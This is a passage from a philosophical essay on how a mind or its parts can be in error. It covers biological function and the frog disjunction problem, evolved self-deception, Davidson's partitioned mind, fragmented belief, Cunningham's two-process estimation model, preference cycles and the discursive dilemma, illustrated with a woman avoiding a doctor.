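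Counting only what causes the thought "horse" in good light repairs the account only if someone can explain why good light matters without saying that people identify horses correctly in it.

### The frog and the pellet

In the 1980s, the American philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan turned to biology for a standard that dispositions couldn't provide. They took a thing's function to be, roughly, what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and making noise isn't.

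A function in this sense differs from a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when it malfunctions and can't secrete any. What the gland does can therefore differ from what it is supposed to do, regardless of anyone's opinion.

The usual example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark things moving past, including both flies and airgun pellets. Its dispositions don't distinguish the two, since both set off the same state in its visual system, but its history does. A similar state triggered the tongues of the frog's ancestors, which often caught flies this way. Eating the flies helped them leave descendants with the same wiring, while pellets contributed nothing.

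To settle what the frog's state means, Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use it, such as those that control the tongue, and at what had to be present for them to do what selection favoured them for. They needed food, so the state means something like "food there" and is false when there is only a pellet. Dretske looks at what the state has the function of indicating. If that is food or flies, both accounts imply that a laboratory frog that snaps at pellets all day is wrong every time, however reliably it snaps.

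But the history doesn't settle how to describe what the ancestors caught. In their ponds, the things that set off the tongue were usually flies, food and small dark moving things all at once. If the state means "food", the frog is wrong about the pellet but right about an edible beetle. If it means "fly", the frog is wrong about both. If it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about the pellet too, even though the pellet isn't food. Fodor argued in 1990 that selection can't determine which of these the state means, because a frog that catches flies does equally well however the flies are described.

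According to Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the most common reply draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Elliott Sober. He describes a toy that sieves balls by size, in which the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, one could say that selection favoured the frog's mechanism because it caught food, and that the food's darkness was incidental. But the frog finds its food by that darkness, so being food and being dark both help to explain why the mechanism spread. Artiga reports that Goode and Griffiths seriously attacked the reply.

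*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and says it still hasn't been satisfactorily solved. Opinions differ on how bad this is. In a blog post called *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher reports hearing from three colleagues with ties to Rutgers University that the whole project failed and nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The philosopher thinks the project made important progress.

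Function may leave it vague whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", but this seems only a limited problem for the possibility of error. If a faulty nerve sets off the state when nothing is there, the frog is wrong on any of these readings.

### False beliefs from a system that works

Fear presumably has a function too, such as getting an animal away from danger. A part of the mind need not have the function of making beliefs true, so it might do its job by making some of them false.

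In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett distinguished false beliefs that come from a breakdown in the belief-forming system from those that arise while it is working normally. Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative, comes from a breakdown. A traveller who trusts an out-of-date timetable also believes something false, but her belief-forming system is working normally with limited information.

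McKay and Dennett looked for a rarer kind of false belief, one that selection favoured because it was useful. They set three conditions. The belief must have been useful systematically, not just by luck. It must be a real belief, not just a cautious way of acting, so an owl that flees from anything snake-shaped doesn't qualify if it has no belief about whether the thing is a snake. And the belief itself must have been useful, not only the system that produced it.

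Of the candidates McKay and Dennett surveyed, which included religious beliefs, they accepted only positive illusions, people's tendencies to think somewhat too well of their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. They cited suggestive evidence linking these illusions to better health. But health may also make people optimistic, and a benefit today doesn't show that selection favoured the illusions in the past.

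In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers made the bolder claim that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar may give herself away by seeming nervous, and she has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems, and other people may punish her less if they find out it is false. If Mara wants her employer to think she is well, she will be more convincing if she thinks so too. Von Hippel and Trivers separate conscious from unconscious processes to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived.

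Neil Van Leeuwen had already rejected an earlier version of Trivers's theory in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007). A spandrel is the roughly triangular space beside the curve of an arch, which appears whether or not the builder has any use for it. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception is a similar by-product. People can partly control what they attend to, avoid uncomfortable evidence, and are slow to give up their beliefs. These traits may exist for other reasons, and together they make self-deception possible even if it never helped anyone.

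If self-deception is for deceiving others, we would expect more of it where there is somebody to convince and something to gain. Von Hippel and Trivers would find Mara's self-deception harder to explain if she lived alone, worked for herself and never mentioned the cough to anyone. But a by-product can also be useful, so finding that self-deception sometimes benefits people wouldn't refute Van Leeuwen.

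Suppose Mara does need a doctor. On von Hippel and Trivers's view, her belief is false but may be a success for the part of her that produced it. On Van Leeuwen's view, the belief is also false, but it is more like the noise of the heart, which is neither a success nor a malfunction.

A part can therefore succeed at its function by making the person believe something false. Von Hippel and Trivers's explanation even depends on her treating truth as the standard for the belief. She is convincing only because she believes she is well, and if she regarded this as a useful story, she would be an ordinary liar again. This counts against the sceptic's premise that a person's only standard when she judges is the one the judging process applied. The process may have responded only to what would convince other people, while she took herself to be judging her health.

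Functional theories of meaning have trouble explaining useful false beliefs. If the belief "I will recover" helped our ancestors whether or not they recovered, it is unclear why it should mean that they would recover. Defenders of Millikan's functional theory could reply that the belief gets its meaning from component ideas, such as the idea of recovery, which people use in many other thoughts whose usefulness does depend on their being true.

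### Whether functional standards are real

One can accept all this and still doubt that a function is a standard, since natural selection has no intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of functional theories regard functional norms as descriptive. Saying that a gland is supposed to secrete melatonin describes the history of such glands, and without a further premise, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. On this view, malfunction is real, but it isn't by itself a reason to change anything.

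Austin and colleagues want to show that mistakes are a real feature of nature, but they conclude that their first-pass definition, which refers to a state that was "supposed to" occur, can't show this. Suppose a hungry frog misses a fly because sunlight on the pond dazzles it. The frog seems to have failed to do what it was supposed to do, but a miss is just what we should expect given the exact angle of the light and the condition of the frog's eyes and legs. Smith's mistakes disappeared in a similar way when we let her answers define the function she was calculating.

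Their new account starts from an experiment with spiders. In 1954 the pharmacologist Peter Witt gave spiders various drugs, hoping to make them spin on demand for colleagues who wanted to film a web being built but kept missing the moment. This didn't work, but the drugs changed the shape of the webs in characteristic ways. Spiders on marijuana, for instance, always left the outer part of the web without its spiral threads. Such a web is normal for a spider on marijuana, so if it is a mistake, that can't be because it is abnormal for a spider in that condition.

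Austin and colleagues think that spinning a bad web is a mistake because of how it later affects the spider. The web catches too few insects, so the spider gets less energy and becomes less able to do the things that spiders do. In general, they say, an organism makes a mistake when its activity reduces, or threatens to reduce, its ability to flourish, which means exercising the capacities characteristic of its kind. The spider's activity has causal feedback, because what it does now affects how well it can act later. Electrons have no such feedback and can't flourish, so they can't make mistakes.

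Whether something is a mistake depends on the organism and its surroundings. A person who jumps off a cliff flapping his arms makes a mistake, but an eagle that jumps off flapping its wings doesn't. A spider's odd web might work better than a normal one in a place with different insects. Mistakes still aren't a matter of opinion, since we have to investigate whether a web catches insects and whether the spider needs them.

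This is a persuasive account of spiders' webs, and it gives a standard that depends neither on what the spider is disposed to do nor on what anyone thinks of it. A critic could still accept every fact about the web and ask why the spider ought to flourish. The account is also less convincing for beliefs. If overestimating her chances helps a patient recover, her belief is false but isn't a mistake by the standard of flourishing. If an accurate diagnosis makes her despair, believing it may count as a mistake. So flourishing can't replace truth as the standard for beliefs, even if it is a good standard for much of what organisms do.

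Flourishing can also conflict with selected function. Selected function depends on what helped an organism's ancestors reproduce, while flourishing depends on what happens to the organism itself now. A tendency to self-deception could have spread because it helped our ancestors persuade their neighbours, and could still leave Mara with an untreated illness. The part of her that produced the belief would then have done what it was selected to do. By the standard of flourishing, her judgement would still be a mistake, because it damages Mara's life, and her fear has no life of its own that could go well instead.

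## Parts of a mind that hold different beliefs

If we say that Mara's fear did its job, we treat the fear as a part of her that can succeed while she fails. Dividing a person this way needs an argument, and the most influential one comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection of his essays. He thought we can't make sense of some kinds of irrationality unless the mind has parts. The simplest parts to consider differ only in their beliefs, because none of them gains from another's errors.

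### Failing by one's own standards

In his 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality", Davidson points out that we understand people by finding reasons for what they do and think. In an example he takes from Hume, a man exercises because he wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise will help. Beliefs also depend on other beliefs. We can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless he has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. So to interpret people at all, we have to find them largely rational.

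Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" because only a creature that reasons can reason badly. If we explain the failure by finding good reasons for it, it no longer looks irrational, but if we find no reasons, we lose our grounds for saying that the person had a belief or an intention at all.

This problem arises when someone fails by her own standards. Much of what people call irrational doesn't involve such a failure. Climbing Everest without oxygen may be foolish, but we can easily explain it if the climber has gathered the facts and weighed the danger against her ambitions. In Davidson's main example of the puzzling kind, adapted from Freud, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt someone, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. If he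 does this while thinking that, everything considered, it isn't worth the time and trouble, he is akratic.

In Davidson's example, a man goes back to move a branch because it could endanger other people, even though he thinks he has better reasons not to. According to Davidson, the man's desire to move the branch plays two roles. It is one of the considerations he weighs, and he finds it the weaker one. It also makes him ignore his own principle that one should do what one judges best, everything considered. The desire gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, but no argument against it.

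Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. A young man wishes he had shapely calves, and the wish makes him believe he has them. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason to want it, but his pleasure isn't evidence about his legs. In both examples, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

### Why this seems to require a partition

Davidson finds it hard to see how, in a single, unified mind, one mental state could cause another without being a reason for it. If we think of the cause as a blind force, the result is merely non-rational, like a sneeze, but if we think of it as a reason, the result seems rational. This kind of cause is easier to understand between two people. Suppose you want your neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there. She wants a closer look and comes in. Your desire caused hers, but it wasn't her reason for coming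 in, and she may know nothing about it.

Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent parts. He proposes a partition, a division of the mind that lets a state in one part cause a state in another without being a reason for it.

A partition would also explain how people can hold contradictory beliefs. Someone may believe that he is bald and also believe that he isn't. But Davidson doubts that anyone could believe that he is both bald and not bald, since the contradiction would be too plain. A person can hold both beliefs only if he doesn't put them together.

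Donald Davidson's "Deception and Division" (1986) describes Carlos, who is about to take his driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He knows that the evidence as a whole points to failure, but the thought is painful, so he dwells on the encouraging evidence until he believes that he will pass. He hasn't forgotten the discouraging evidence, and the fear it causes sustains his belief. He has instead walled off the requirement of total evidence, the rule that one should believe whatever all of one's evidence best supports.

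### Who was irrational

On this account, each part must be more consistent than the person as a whole; otherwise the comparison with two people would fail. The part of Carlos that expects to fail reasons from his record. The part that expects to pass reasons from his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner, which are some evidence, though weak. If each part reasons well enough from what it contains, it is hard to say who is irrational.

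On Davidson's view, the mistake has to belong to the whole person rather than to one part. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), he argues that no belief is irrational by itself, only in combination with others. He gives the example of an afternoon in Princeton when he walked into his next-door neighbour's house, thinking it was his own. He wasn't surprised to find the neighbour's wife there, he accepted her offer of a drink, and he assumed that his own wife had moved the furniture. Eventually he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his living room. His belief that he was at home wasn't irrational by itself. But he also believed, like everyone else, that someone who keeps having to invent strange explanations should consider other possibilities, and he hadn't considered any. The mistake was in how his beliefs fitted together, and only the whole person has all of them.

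This gives Davidson a reply to the sceptic's premise that a person's only standard is the one the judging process applied. He holds that some standards belong to anyone who has beliefs. A creature that didn't generally adjust to evidence wouldn't have beliefs, so Carlos cannot opt out of the requirement of total evidence, and it remains his even while he has walled it off. Davidson's interpreter has to assume this requirement before she can tell what Carlos believes, whereas the attempt to find Smith's rule for "+" starts from the answers Smith gives. The reply works only for very basic standards. Davidson says there is no definite list of them, and it would be hard to justify including looking after one's lungs.

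Carlos seems to meet the agency requirement, because he tries to change his own mind by directing his attention and perhaps looking for encouraging signs. Davidson locates the irrational step in drawing the boundary between parts of the mind. If that simply happened to Carlos, it would be more like an accident than a mistake.

Time can separate beliefs too. *Self-Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal activities and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators question her a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She knew the truth when she forged the diary, and she reasons properly from it later. She has caused her own false belief without having to hold two contradictory beliefs at once.

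### What counts as a part

The seriousness of the objections to dividing the mind depends on what a part is. In *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, Henden distinguishes three accounts. In the one he attributes to Davidson, a part is a group of beliefs and desires that causes something it doesn't justify. Such a part may last no longer than the akratic action. For Sebastian Gardner, parts are more permanent and form around goals. Someone who accepts another drink at a party after judging that she shouldn't may have one cluster of attitudes built around pleasure and another around achievement. Her desire for the drink becomes stronger by joining the first. For David Pears, parts are agents that can plan. One might distract the rest of the mind from the reasons against the drink, or invent reasons for it.

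Pears's parts count as strong because they can scheme against each other. A weak part is only a set of attitudes that fails to interact with the others in the usual rational way. Philosophers disagree about which kind Davidson had in mind. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, treats him as the main defender of the strong view, on which one part of the mind deceives another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his division relatively modest. What Davidson wrote supports the modest reading, since he denied that a division needs "a little agent" inside it and said that the parts overlap. For instance, Carlos's two beliefs both depend on his knowing what a driving test is.

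Strong parts are hard to believe in. Van Leeuwen points out that a part that deceives the rest of the mind would need the goal of deceiving it, a contrary belief of its own, a way of passing on information and some knowledge of what the rest of the mind already knows. Mark Johnston objected that this turns the self-deceiver into the victim of "something like multiple-personality". If we explain a person's self-deception by supposing there is a smaller person inside her, we may also need to explain how that smaller person can be irrational. Gardner and Johnston developed this objection in different ways, and Henden finds it fairly plausible.

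Jean-Paul Sartre had made a similar complaint about Freud in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Freud described a censor that keeps unwelcome thoughts out of consciousness. Sartre replied that the censor has to recognise a thought to keep it out, and must also hide that it is doing so. The censor then knows the truth and conceals it, which is what was puzzling about the self-deceiver.

Weak parts largely escape Sartre's objection, because no censor has to guard the boundary between them. Van Leeuwen describes how a person might avoid evidence without one. A businesswoman has a lot of evidence that her company will fail and a little evidence that it won't, such as one good day of sales. She finds it unpleasant to think about the evidence of failure, so her attention drifts to the good day. No part of her plans this. A milder version of the objection remains, though, because she must have understood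 the evidence of failure well enough to find it unpleasant.

Sartre was also worried about responsibility. If Mara's fear were an agent with its own intentions, she could blame it for keeping her from the doctor, as she might blame a friend who hid her phone. If the fear is a weak part, she has no such excuse, because there is nobody else to blame.

### Whether the mind needs dividing at all

In 1989, John Heil objected that the partition of the mind is superfluous. If someone insults Wayne after judging that they had better not, Heil thinks the desire to insult him may simply have more power to move them than they think it deserves.

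Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that this explains how the man came to act against his judgement, but not how one mind can hold the attitudes involved. On Davidson's theory, the man's judgement that he had better not insult Wayne is conditional on the reasons he considered, while his intention is an unconditional judgement that the insult is desirable. The two judgements don't contradict each other on their own, but they conflict when combined with the principle that he should act on what he judges best. Amen argues that holding all three in an undivided mind would mean accepting an open contradiction, so something has to keep the principle and the intention apart.

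Amen's reply succeeds only if an intention is a kind of judgement. If it isn't, the man who insults Wayne has broken his own principle the way people break promises. That is a failing, but he can do it without believing anything contradictory.

Henden also thinks that the flower example supports less than it seems to. Your desire brought your neighbour into the garden indirectly, by making her notice a flower. Similarly, a desire for a drink could lead someone to accept one by making her ignore her principle. This process has several steps, but they needn't occur in separate parts of the mind. The thought of how calming the wine would be may just strengthen her desire without changing her judgement. In that case, calling the desire a part of the mind adds nothing to saying that it was stronger than it should have been.

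Alfred Mele also explains self-deception without dividing the mind. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) attributes most of the puzzles about it to the assumption that deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else on purpose. He once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on his desk, and so deceived him in the sense of causing a false belief, without intending to or knowing better. A later version of his account, which Van Leeuwen reproduces, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception: the person acquires a false belief, her motives bias how she treats the relevant evidence, this biased treatment produces the belief in the ordinary way, and the evidence she has supports the opposite belief more strongly. These conditions don't require her to know the truth deep down.

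Mele relies partly on a 1987 experiment in which Ziva Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In another study, where the reported danger was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have looked harder for flaws or read the article less carefully, and they could have done either without planning to deceive themselves. Because the experiment compared groups, it can't show that any particular woman drew the wrong conclusion, but it suggests that a threat can change how people treat evidence.

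Critics say that Mele's account can't explain why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports his example of a man accused of treason, whose parents and CIA colleagues may all hope that he is innocent. The parents would suffer greatly if they wrongly thought him guilty, whereas the colleagues would be in danger if they wrongly thought him innocent. Mele suggests that the parents will therefore need less evidence to believe in his innocence. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people often don't deceive themselves even when doing so risks the less harmful error. Another objection is that self-deceivers seem to know what to avoid. If a businesswoman doesn't suspect that her company is failing, it is odd that she stays away from her accountant.

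Mele may not have explained every case, but he has probably explained enough that self-deception alone doesn't require us to divide the mind. We can also call the resulting belief an error without deciding whether the mind is divided. Van Leeuwen reports wide agreement that self-deceivers have evidence which, by their usual standards, should have led them to the better-supported belief. Mara knows she has been coughing for eight weeks. If she would normally take that as a reason to see a doctor, she has failed to meet her own standard, whether or not her mind is divided.

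### Fragmented belief

People often fail to use what they know even when they have no motive for ignoring it. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. If "roughly" means within 20 degrees, the first two imply that the street and the railway meet at an angle of at least 50 degrees.

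Lewis said that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which he used on different occasions. Each fragment was consistent, but none contained all three beliefs. When he put the three together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

This is fragmented belief, in which a person has sets of beliefs that are used separately and need not agree. It is a much less exotic idea than Freud's censor, because it doesn't require any part of Lewis's mind to aim at getting him lost. Mara might tell a colleague that anyone who coughs for more than a month should see a doctor but, when she is trying to sleep, think of her own cough only as a nuisance. Neither thought is false, but she has to combine them to see what follows.

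Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can be a sensible way to organise a mind. If perception gives us beliefs automatically, before we have checked them, one false belief could immediately affect everything else in a fully unified mind. Fragmentation limits how far the error spreads. Egan thinks this could make it worthwhile even for a mind with unlimited memory and processing power.

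In "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience", Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo start with a mind that can't see everything that follows from what it believes. They represent such a mind by listing the information available to it for each kind of choice. An example from Cunningham's *Biases and Implicit Knowledge* (2013) shows why this might be necessary. Most people struggle to say whether any English word has five vowels in a row, but they see at once that "queueing" does, so the information is available to them only for the second question. On Elga and Rayo's theory, a rational person needn't notice every consequence of her beliefs, but she should often spend some time thinking to combine her fragmented beliefs.

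In "Against Fragmentation" (2014), Aaron Norby objected that fragmentation explains very little. Whenever someone seems to believe a thing on Monday and not on Tuesday, we can say that she used different fragments, but we may only have redescribed the inconsistency. Norby is right that fragments are too easy to postulate unless we have an independent way of telling where one ends and another begins. But we can see that Lewis went wrong without mapping his fragments, because he had the information he needed and hadn't combined it.

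### Two processes with one goal

Combining information can also fail when someone is trying hard to do it. In the economist Tom Cunningham's mathematical model of this, an automatic process and conscious judgement are shared-goal parts, meaning that they have different information but the same goal, which is to estimate a quantity as accurately as possible.

Call the quantity *v*, for example the value of a house to its buyer. Both processes know some surface features of the case, *x*. The automatic process has also learned from experience what such features usually mean, and this knowledge is *α*. Conscious judgement knows some further facts, *z*, such as which features don't matter here. It can't look up *α* directly and receives only the automatic process's overall estimate, which a person experiences as a feeling about the house. Writing E[*v* | …] for the best estimate of *v* given some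 information, the model has three estimates:

Automatic process: E₁ = E[*v* | *x*, *α*]

Conscious judgement: E₂ = E[*v* | *x*, *z*, E₁]

Pooled information: Eₚ = E[*v* | *x*, *z*, *α*]

Cunningham defines the bias of conscious judgement as E₂ − Eₚ, the person's considered estimate minus the estimate she would have reached if all the information had been in one place.

He explains the model with an auction where baseball cards are sold in packets. You attend it with your sister, who remembers what every card is worth but can't spot a fake. You can spot fakes but don't know the prices. She tells you only what she thinks each packet is worth in total.

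In an invented example, you expect any card to be worth about $10 and are equally unsure about all of them. A packet contains two cards, and you can see that the second is a fake. Your sister, who ignores the possibility of fakes because they are rare, values the packet at $40. You can't tell how she divided the $40 between the cards, so you bid $20, your best guess for the genuine one. In fact, she counted $10 for the genuine card and $30 for the fake. Another packet contains the same genuine card with a fake of a different $10 card. She values this packet at $20, and you bid $10. Your bid changed by $10 because the packets contained different fakes, even though you knew both fakes were worthless.

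Ignoring your sister wouldn't solve the problem, because she knows things about the genuine card that you don't. *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making* (Cunningham, 2015) discusses a similar case, in which someone viewing apartments knows that the day's weather is irrelevant. Sunshine still makes her feel better about an apartment, and she can't correct for it exactly because she doesn't know how much it added. If she ignored the feeling altogether, she would also lose whatever she had correctly noticed about the apartment.

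If your sister knows everything about cards from A to M and you know everything about cards from N to Z, you can add your estimates together without bias. The bias arises when one person's information changes what the other's means, as your knowledge of the fakes changes the meaning of her total. In an extreme example from Cunningham's earlier paper, each process has one clue, either 0 or 1, about whether *v* is 0 or 1. Neither clue is informative alone. If the clues match, the chance that *v* is 1 rises from a half to two thirds, and if they differ, it falls to zero. But the automatic process reports only its estimate, which is always a half, so conscious judgement learns nothing from it.

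The model also predicts that people will be more consistent when they compare cases side by side. If you had heard your sister's totals for both packets together, you would have made the same bid for each. With the invented numbers and the same bell-shaped uncertainty about every card, that bid is about $16.67, which is still too high.

Cunningham built the model to explain two findings that are hard to explain with the simpler theory that people are biased because they don't bother to think. Higher stakes tend to reduce biases without eliminating them, and many inconsistencies shrink or disappear when people judge the options together. For example, an online shopper may respond differently to a toy that costs $10 and the same toy at $7 with $3 for shipping, but be indifferent when she sees both offers at once. Because Cunningham designed the model to explain such findings, they support it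 only modestly. The model does show that two processes can together produce a wrong answer even when both are directed at finding the right one and reason as well as they can.

### Error as a departure from pooled information

When the parts share a goal, we can therefore define a mistake as a departure from what their combined information supports. This doesn't favour one part's standard over another's, because they all have the goal of reaching the estimate that this information justifies. If the apartment hunter later realises that the sunshine misled her, she has combined more of the information she already had, and the earlier estimate served no separate goal of her automatic process. The sceptic therefore has no grounds for dismissing her later judgement as that of a competing part.

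A judgement that meets this standard can still be false, because Mara and all her parts might not know something that only an X-ray would reveal.

An error in this sense isn't always a mistake either, since it may have been unavoidable. Cunningham informally defines bias as "avoidable misjudgment", but in his model conscious judgement already makes the best use of the estimate it receives. The apartment hunter can't avoid the error if she has seen only one apartment. After she has seen several in different weather, she can work out how much the sunshine affects her and discount it. So if she had time to see more apartments and didn't, we can reasonably call her error a mistake.

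The definition also assumes that the pooled information supports a definite answer. In the model it does, because both processes agree on how likely everything was before they received their separate information. Lewis couldn't have pooled his three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway, because together they were contradictory. He had to go back to the sources of those beliefs, perhaps a map or the memory of a walk, and decide how much to trust each. If two parts of a person trust different sources from the outset, we may not be able to tell which part is in error, even if they share a goal.

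### Parts that resist new information

People can keep a belief even when they have information that should change it. Kaj Sotala describes a case in his 2019 summary of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. Richard, a therapy client, doubted himself at work although he was doing well. In therapy, he discovered that he expected people to hate him if he seemed confident, because he associated confidence with his domineering father. He then saw a colleague confidently make a suggestion in a meeting, and nobody minded. When the therapist had him keep this memory and the old expectation in mind together, the expectation stopped influencing him.

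One case reported by therapists is weak evidence about how minds work in general, but it is a useful test of the definition. Richard had presumably met confident people whom others liked long before that meeting. If so, his pooled information already counted against the expectation, so it was an error by that standard even though it persisted.

Resistance can itself be based on a belief. Suppose a part of Richard kept him from reconsidering because it treated confidence as dangerous to him. Its goal would be to keep him safe, which the rest of him also wanted. His experience at work could help show whether speaking up was dangerous. If it was safe, the part was wrong about how to achieve its goal.

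Mara's fear might be similar. It may keep her from the doctor because some part of her believes that a diagnosis would only cause suffering and that treatment wouldn't help. Information about treatment could then show that the fear was mistaken. But if the fear's only goal is to keep bad news away, even news that would help her, it could have all the information she has and still keep her at home.

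## Parts of a mind that want different things

Two parts of a mind are rivals if their goals conflict, so that one gains when the other loses. Mara has rival parts if her fear wants only to keep bad news away and another part of her wants to be well. Each part may be consistent even though Mara as a whole is not.

### Three rankings that make a circle

Suppose Mara has a free morning and can see the doctor, go in to work or stay in bed. One part of her worries about her health, so it ranks the doctor first, and work above bed because work would take her mind off her cough. An ambitious part ranks work first and the doctor last, since a doctor might tell her to take a month off. A tired part ranks bed first and work last.

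| Part | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | doctor | work | bed |
| Ambitious | work | bed | doctor |
| Tired | bed | doctor | work |

Suppose also that she compares two options at a time and does what most of her parts prefer. The worried and tired parts would rather see the doctor than go to work. Two parts also prefer work to bed, and two prefer bed to the doctor. Whichever option she picks, there is another that two of her three parts prefer.

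What she does then depends on the order in which she considers her options. If she first chooses between the doctor and work, she picks the doctor, but then picks bed over the doctor. If she starts with work and bed, she picks work, but then picks the doctor over work. She always ends up with the option she considered last, although none of her parts cares about the order.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in elections. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to individuals. Economists usually assume that a person's preferences can be written as numbers, with a higher number for an option the person prefers, which rules out cycles. May argued that people's preferences sometimes do form cycles, and that we should expect this of anyone who judges by several criteria.

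It is hard to show that someone really has a cycle. Suppose Mara's parts take turns, each answering a third of the questions she is asked. She will choose the doctor over work, work over bed, and bed over the doctor, each two thirds of the time. A psychologist who tallied her answers would find a cycle, although every answer came from a consistent ranking. *Risky decision making* argues that several experiments that seemed to show cycles had not properly allowed for such mixtures of consistent preferences or for random slips. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Four models that rule out cycles explained their choices better overall than four that allow them. So cycles may be rarer than May thought, but his example still shows that a person can have a cycle without any part of them being confused.

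### The discursive dilemma

Beliefs can combine just as badly. Suppose all three of Mara's parts agree that she should go to the doctor if, and only if, the cough has lasted too long and a doctor could help. They disagree about whether each condition is met and whether she should go.

| Part | The cough has lasted too long | A doctor could help | I should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | yes | yes | yes |
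| Ambitious | yes | no | no |
| Tired | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each part reasons correctly from what it believes. But if Mara believes whatever most of her parts believe, she accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it first attracted attention as a problem for courts with several judges.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that combines several sets of judgements into one, where the judgements include two claims, the claim that both are true, and the denials of all of these. We might want the procedure to accept whatever views the parts hold, as long as each part's views are consistent, to count every part equally, and to decide every claim by the same rule, using only the parts' opinions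 of that claim. They proved that no procedure can meet all these conditions and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

Mara's case proves this for three parts. If the procedure counts the parts equally and treats all claims alike, whether Mara accepts a claim can depend only on how many parts accept it. Two parts accept that the cough has lasted too long and one denies it. Mara has to accept either the claim or its denial, but not both, so the procedure must follow either the two or the one, and she contradicts herself either way. If it follows the two, she accepts both premises but can't accept the conclusion, which only one part supports. If it follows the one, she accepts the conclusion because one part does, but denies that the cough has lasted too long because one part does.

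Mara has made an error of inference that none of her parts made. Her case is like that of Davidson in his neighbour's house, whose beliefs went wrong only in combination. She could correct the error by drawing the conclusion from the premises and going to the doctor, against the opinion of two of her parts. Or she could stay at home and give up a premise that most of her parts accept. The theorem doesn't favour either repair, because it shows that something is wrong with her set of judgements but not which judgement is wrong. An author is in a similar position when admitting in a preface that the book contains mistakes, without knowing which claims are mistaken.

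Parts of a mind don't literally vote, and a mind might avoid the problem by giving the worried part more weight, or by letting a very confident opinion about one claim affect the others. But then it no longer counts the parts equally or considers each claim separately, and we need a reason for the weights it uses.

### Inconsistency as a bargain

So far, conflict between parts has explained how a person can make a mistake. One can also use it to argue that she hasn't made one, because what looks like a mistake is a reasonable compromise between her parts.

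de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, do this for two well-known findings about shopping and other everyday choices. Suppose two flats cost the same. The first is near better schools, the second is closer to work, and people choose each about equally often. Now add a third flat that is worse than the second in both respects but still closer to work than the first. Hardly anyone wants it, but most people now choose the second flat. This is the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, the added flat is even closer to work than the second but has even worse schools. Again most people move to the second flat, which is now in the middle.

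This makes no sense for someone with a single ranking, since a flat she doesn't take shouldn't change her mind about the other two. De Clippel and Eliaz instead imagine that she has two selves, one that cares about the journey to work and one that cares about schools. Each self gives a flat one point for every available flat it ranks below that one. Each flat then has two scores, and she chooses the flat whose lower score is highest.

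With only two flats, each scores 1 from one self and 0 from the other, so both have a lower score of 0 and they tie. Adding the flat that is worse than the second in both respects breaks the tie. The first flat then scores 0 for the journey and 2 for schools, the second scores 2 and 1, and the added flat scores 1 and 0. The selves agree on the second flat because its lower score is 1 and the others' is 0. In the compromise case, the first flat scores 0 and 2, the second scores 1 and 1, and the added flat scores 2 and 0, so the second wins again.

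This explanation is elegant because one rule produces both effects. De Clippel and Eliaz cite a 1989 study in which the same people showed both to about the same degree, and they call the effects robust. But in 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that the attraction effect often disappeared when people saw or tried the products instead of reading numbers about them. The settlement is also not obviously fair.

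The self that cares about schools gives up its favourite flat because of a third flat that neither self would choose. A letting agent who understood the rule could steer the person's choice by adding bad flats to the list.

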